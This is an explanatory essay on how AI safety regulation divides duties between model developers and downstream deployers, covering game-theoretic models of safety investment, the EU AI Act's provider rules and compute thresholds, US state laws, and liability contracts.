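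Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this problem as a game between a general-purpose developer, G, and a specialist, D, that adapts G's model to one use. G works first and raises the model's safety from 0 to β₀. D then raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is *r*β₁. G receives a share δ of it and D receives the rest. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds:

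G's payoff = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

D's payoff = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Suppose *r* = 4, the companies split revenue equally (δ = 0.5), and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are both 1. D then earns 2 from each unit of safety. Adding *x* units costs *x*², so the next small addition costs 2*x* per unit. D stops at *x* = 1, where that cost reaches 2, however much G has done. G stops at 1 for the same reason. Final safety is 2, and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 after costs.

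Now suppose a regulator requires D's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6. The product already exceeds that, but the rule lets G do nothing and leave D to reach 1.6 alone. G then earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 at no cost. D earns 3.2 − 1.6² = 0.64, which is still better than abandoning the product. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6.

| Minimum for G | Minimum for D | G's work, β₀ | Final safety, β₁ | G's payoff | D's payoff |
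|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| None | 2.5 | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

With these numbers, a minimum for D alone has no effect below 1.5, reduces safety between 1.5 and 2, and increases it above 2. Above 2, however, G does only enough to keep D from quitting, so D earns nothing. If D's minimum is 1.6, adding a minimum of 1.2 for G raises final safety to 2.2. D's minimum then no longer matters, so the rule for G would have been enough by itself.

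The last row shows a better use of two rules, with both companies earning more than they would without regulation. Each company normally does too little because it pays the full cost of its own work but gets only half the revenue from it. Both would gain if both did more, but neither can trust the other to keep a promise to do so. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" in this situation, and suggest that this role may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

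The calculation above is not from the paper, and it keeps the revenue share fixed. In the paper, the companies bargain over the share after they learn the rules, which can change the result a lot. With a minimum of 1.6 for D, the two could agree to cut G's share to just under 40%. G would then prefer to do some of the work again, final safety would return to 2, and the companies would have about 5.9 to divide instead of 3.84. Such a deal is harder to reach when the minimum is closer to 2. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed share between 0 and 1, some minimum for D backfires, but this doesn't mean a typical one does or that the loss is large. In their own example with bargaining, the minimum is 0.49 and unregulated safety is 0.5, so safety falls by only 2%.

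They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose the product's performance as well as its safety. Weak rules for D still backfired in some of these games, and the rules that benefited both companies placed roughly equal demands on each.

The model leaves out several things that matter in real supply chains. It lets D only add safety, but in practice fine-tuning often removes it. It treats G's and D's safety work as interchangeable, but a hospital can't filter an AI model's training data, and a developer can't check which patient is asking a question. Customers pay for all the safety in the model, so companies have no reason to protect strangers, such as the employees whose wages a thief steals. The model also has no malicious users and assumes the regulator can measure safety and enforce the rules perfectly.

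### Why another model finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) reaches a different result. Its model has one developer and several competing customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give travelers bad legal advice about cancellations. Each agency wants a certain level of safety and makes up any shortfall in the developer's work. If an agency wants 100 units of safety and the developer's work is worth 60, the agency adds 40. If the developer's work is worth only 30, the agency adds 70, and the product is just as safe.

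Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper to that paper's simple cost formula and limited treatment of competition and bargaining. The most important assumption seems to be how the downstream company responds. In the first game, D adds 1 unit no matter what G does, so any cut by G makes the product less safe. In Tsoy's model, companies aim for a fixed level of safety and make up for the cut. His model better describes a bank that has set a maximum error rate for its chatbot, while the first game is closer to a small firm that always spends two weeks on testing. Neither paper measures which kind of firm is more common.

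The developer in Tsoy's paper also bargains at a different time. It negotiates fees after doing its safety work, so it can charge more for a safer model. If a regulator sets a strict minimum safety standard for the agencies, the developer's work saves them part of the cost of complying. The developer can collect some of that saving, so it does at least as much safety work as before.

Even so, the developer may do too little. Suppose a $1 million improvement to the model would save each of 100 customers $20,000 in accident costs, or $2 million in total. If the developer can raise each fee by only $8,000, it would collect $800,000, so it doesn't make the improvement. The customers would gain by jointly paying the remaining $200,000, but they negotiate separately.

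Requiring a minimum contribution from the developer can fix this, though in Tsoy's model a moderate minimum mainly shifts work from the agencies to the developer. If a rule raises the developer's contribution from 30 to 60, the agencies cut theirs from 70 to 40. The product is no safer, but it costs less to make because the developer does the work once for everyone. Only a minimum above 100 increases safety. If the minimum is too strict, the developer may leave the market.

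Tsoy considers ordinary errors but not catastrophic risks, and he assumes perfect enforcement. Together, the two papers give a reason to regulate developers even when most of the harm happens downstream. They are much weaker evidence against regulating deployers, because whether such regulation backfires depends on assumptions that are hard to check.

### Who is the provider under EU law?

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce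 these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These duties fall on a model's "provider", which isn't always easy to identify. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples. If a developer uploads a model to another company's website, the developer is the provider, so a hosting site such as Hugging Face doesn't take on these duties just by storing other people's models.

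A developer that supplies a model outside the EU can avoid becoming its EU provider by clearly excluding use of the model there. If a software firm then builds that model into a product and sells it in the EU, the firm becomes the model's EU provider. It would have to provide documentation about a model it didn't train, so it should check the developer's terms before choosing the model.

Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare documentation for regulators or for companies downstream, as long as they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. This exemption saves volunteers and researchers a lot of work, but the companies that fine-tune these models may not learn how the originals were tested, and they need that information most.

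The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The provider, the company that supplies such a system, has most of the duties, but deployers must follow the instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the system. Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could take on the provider's duties.

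The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules. Mayer Brown (2026) says the delay allows time to prepare technical standards and other support. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the new dates as late 2027 or 2028. The EU can already fine developers of general-purpose models, but companies that use such models in hiring don't yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties.

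In the game above, it is safer to regulate the upstream company first. But most of the EU's duties for ordinary models concern documentation and copyright, so they don't guarantee that a developer does any particular amount of safety work. The duties for models with systemic risk come closer to guaranteeing this.

### A third of the original compute

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become a provider. Under the Commission's guideline, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

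Few companies come close to these limits. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit for modifying it is 2.4 × 10²³. A software firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of hospital conversations uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the limit. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the limit.

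A threshold of one third of the original model's training compute spares thousands of small firms from rules designed for large developers. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. The cheap fine-tuning that removed almost all of Llama 2's refusals would have used far less than a third of the model's training compute. Someone could publish a version of a powerful model that answers any request and still be far below the threshold.

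The Commission has some room to act in such a case. Its underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the guidelines call the compute threshold only "indicative". Removing the refusals of a highly capable model could reasonably count as a significant change in systemic risk. But the Commission's FAQ tells companies that they become providers specifically when they exceed a third of the compute, so a company below that limit would have a good argument that it isn't a provider. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

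Under the fallback limits, a developer's secrecy can also increase its customer's legal risk. If a developer used 10²⁶ operations to train a model but kept the number secret, a company modifying the model might have to apply a limit of a third of 10²⁵ operations instead of a third of 10²⁶, which is ten times stricter.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the developer still holds the weights. The European Commission decides case by case which of the two has modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. Responsibility for fine-tuning on the same data could therefore fall on either company, depending on whether the customer downloaded the model.

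A company that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its changes and the new training data. But if the modified model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

A better rule would be based on what a modification does. For example, lawmakers could require any business that distributes a modified version of a systemic-risk model to repeat the original developer's refusal tests and publish the results. This would cost far less than a full set of provider duties. It would cover companies that weaken a model by accident, though it wouldn't stop an anonymous person from uploading a version without refusals.

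### State laws for large developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly regulate the developers of the most powerful models. Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and pay civil penalties if they don't comply. *Mapping AI Policy* describes the two laws as largely similar and as the beginning of a de facto national standard for catastrophic AI risks. Illinois's SB 315 also targets large developers.

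SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These thresholds exempt university laboratories and most start-ups, including a start-up with a small but dangerous biology model.

California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. The developer writes that framework, so promising less reduces its risk of a penalty. Publishing the frameworks helps, because researchers and customers can compare them and criticise weak promises, but it doesn't replace a legal minimum. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company above the law's revenue threshold, so public embarrassment may deter these companies more than the fine.

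| Law | Which layer it binds | Which layers it leaves free | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Base-model developers that supply the EU | Weight-hosting sites, deployers and nearly all companies that fine-tune | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules for modifiers | Adapters that exceed about a third of the original compute | Adapters below the threshold | Same dates |
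| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Suppliers and deployers of systems for listed uses | Deployers in other uses | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Large base-model developers | Hosts, adapters and deployers | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large base-model developers | Hosts, adapters and deployers | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large base-model developers | Hosts, adapters and deployers | |

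"Free" here means free of duties under that law. An employer that uses a biased hiring tool, for instance, can still break discrimination law. None of these laws assigns a general safety role to chip makers or to cloud companies that only rent out computing capacity.

### Should the law regulate uses, developers or both?

People who want to regulate only the uses of AI point out that regulators already know how to supervise hospitals, cars and employers. *Mapping AI Policy* notes that agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration could apply their existing powers and testing methods to products that contain AI. A rule about one use, such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots, also doesn't require anyone to decide whether the underlying model is safe for other purposes.

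Regulating only the uses of AI works well for discrimination and medical errors, but badly when there is no deployer to regulate, as when a criminal runs an open-weight model at home. It also makes every deployer search separately for the same flaw in a shared model. Some products also fall under several regulators. The primer's example is a health chatbot that answers both medical and insurance questions and could face conflicting rules.

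Regulating only developers avoids much of this duplication and puts the duty on the companies that choose the training data. But Laufer and colleagues warn that it may give a "free pass" to specialists who make money from risky uses. A developer could pass every required test and still have no way to stop an employer from using its model to reject applicants unfairly.

Developers also object that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. *Mapping AI Policy* accepts that it may be unfair to blame the creators of an open-source model for one failure among hundreds of applications. This is a strong objection to making developers pay for everything that goes wrong, but a much weaker one to requiring them to test for known dangers and disclose the results, which they can do before they have any customers.

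The case for regulating both companies is strongest when each has a different job. The developer could test for dangerous knowledge and publish what the model refuses, while the hospital's software firm checks the medical advice and has a nurse review urgent cases. If the law gives both the same vague duty to make the product "safe", each may assume the other is doing the work, and small firms will pay lawyers to find out what the duty means. Clear, separate duties are also easier to enforce, because a regulator can ask each company for the test it was supposed to run.

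### Information between companies

A firm can't meet its duties if it doesn't know what happened upstream. Under the AI Act, model providers must therefore tell companies that build on their models about the intended tasks and acceptable uses, the technical specifications, how to integrate the model, and where the training and testing data came from. They must supply this documentation without being asked and keep it up to date.

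Information also has to travel upstream. If the hospital finds that its chatbot gives the wrong dose for children, the developer needs to know, because other hospitals may have the same problem. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls for clearer rules on how companies in the chain should cooperate and tell one another about modifications. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was still writing guidelines on these responsibilities in June 2026.

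CERRE points out that the supplier of a high-risk system may not be able to identify every company upstream, let alone sign a contract with each. It proposes passing information from one company to the next through existing contracts. Companies could publish ordinary facts, share confidential ones with their direct customers, and give the most sensitive material only to regulators. The AI Office could write voluntary model contract terms.

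This is practical because a company already knows its direct suppliers and customers, but important facts can get lost along the way. If each company passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, only 41% are left after four links (0.8⁴ = 0.41). Safety warnings are often harmless to publish, so a developer should put them where every company in the chain can read them and use contracts only for confidential details.

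Contracts should also specify how much notice a supplier must give before changing a model. A hospital that has tested one version needs time to test the next. An urgent security fix can't wait for a month's notice, but the developer can still tell customers the same day what changed.

### Contracts that push the loss downstream

Contracts also decide which company pays when something goes wrong. Suppose a patient wins $2 million from a software firm after its chatbot gives dangerous advice, and the model's developer is 70% at fault, making its share $1.4 million. But the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, which are $50,000. The firm can recover only that amount and must pay the remaining $1.95 million itself.

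The limit also gives the developer less reason to prevent the harm. A repair that makes this case five percentage points less likely would save the developer $70,000 without the limit but only $2,500 with it. The firm would benefit from the repair but can't make it, because it doesn't have the weights.

Tsoy is less concerned about who is initially liable. When he extends his model to make the developer liable for accidents, the results are similar, since companies can adjust their fees to reflect who bears the risk. That seems reasonable for two large companies with good lawyers. But a small firm that accepts standard terms online has little power to negotiate a discount for the risk it takes on, and may not notice the clause that assigns it that risk.

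A contract between two companies doesn't bind the patient, who could still sue the developer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that product-liability rules are hard to apply to model providers. The patient would have to show that a defect in the model caused the injury, but the fault might also lie in the firm's instructions or the records the firm supplied. If the patient can collect only from the firm, and the firm has $300,000, the patient bears most of the loss.

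The same work describes a mismatch inside organisations, where the person who approves an AI system's final step may be liable while the designer of the component that supplied the wrong information is not. In the hospital, that could leave a nurse responsible for approving an answer based on another patient's record. The work starts from the principle that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the law does not hold liable will tend to invest too little in preventing it. It concludes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated this liability along the chain.

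Some lawmakers have closed particular gaps. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to *Mapping AI Policy*. The law doesn't settle how a developer and a deployer should divide the damages. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and doesn't allow a contract to remove an injured person's claim. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but a job applicant who suffers discrimination would need to use another law.

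Companies can still use contracts to make each party pay for harm that was under its control. The developer could agree to pay for harm caused by a change it didn't announce, and the software firm for harm caused by ignoring a documented limit. Small firms can rarely obtain such terms themselves, so the AI Office could include them in its model contracts. Lawmakers could go further and make a liability limit unenforceable when a developer knew about a dangerous flaw and didn't tell its customers.
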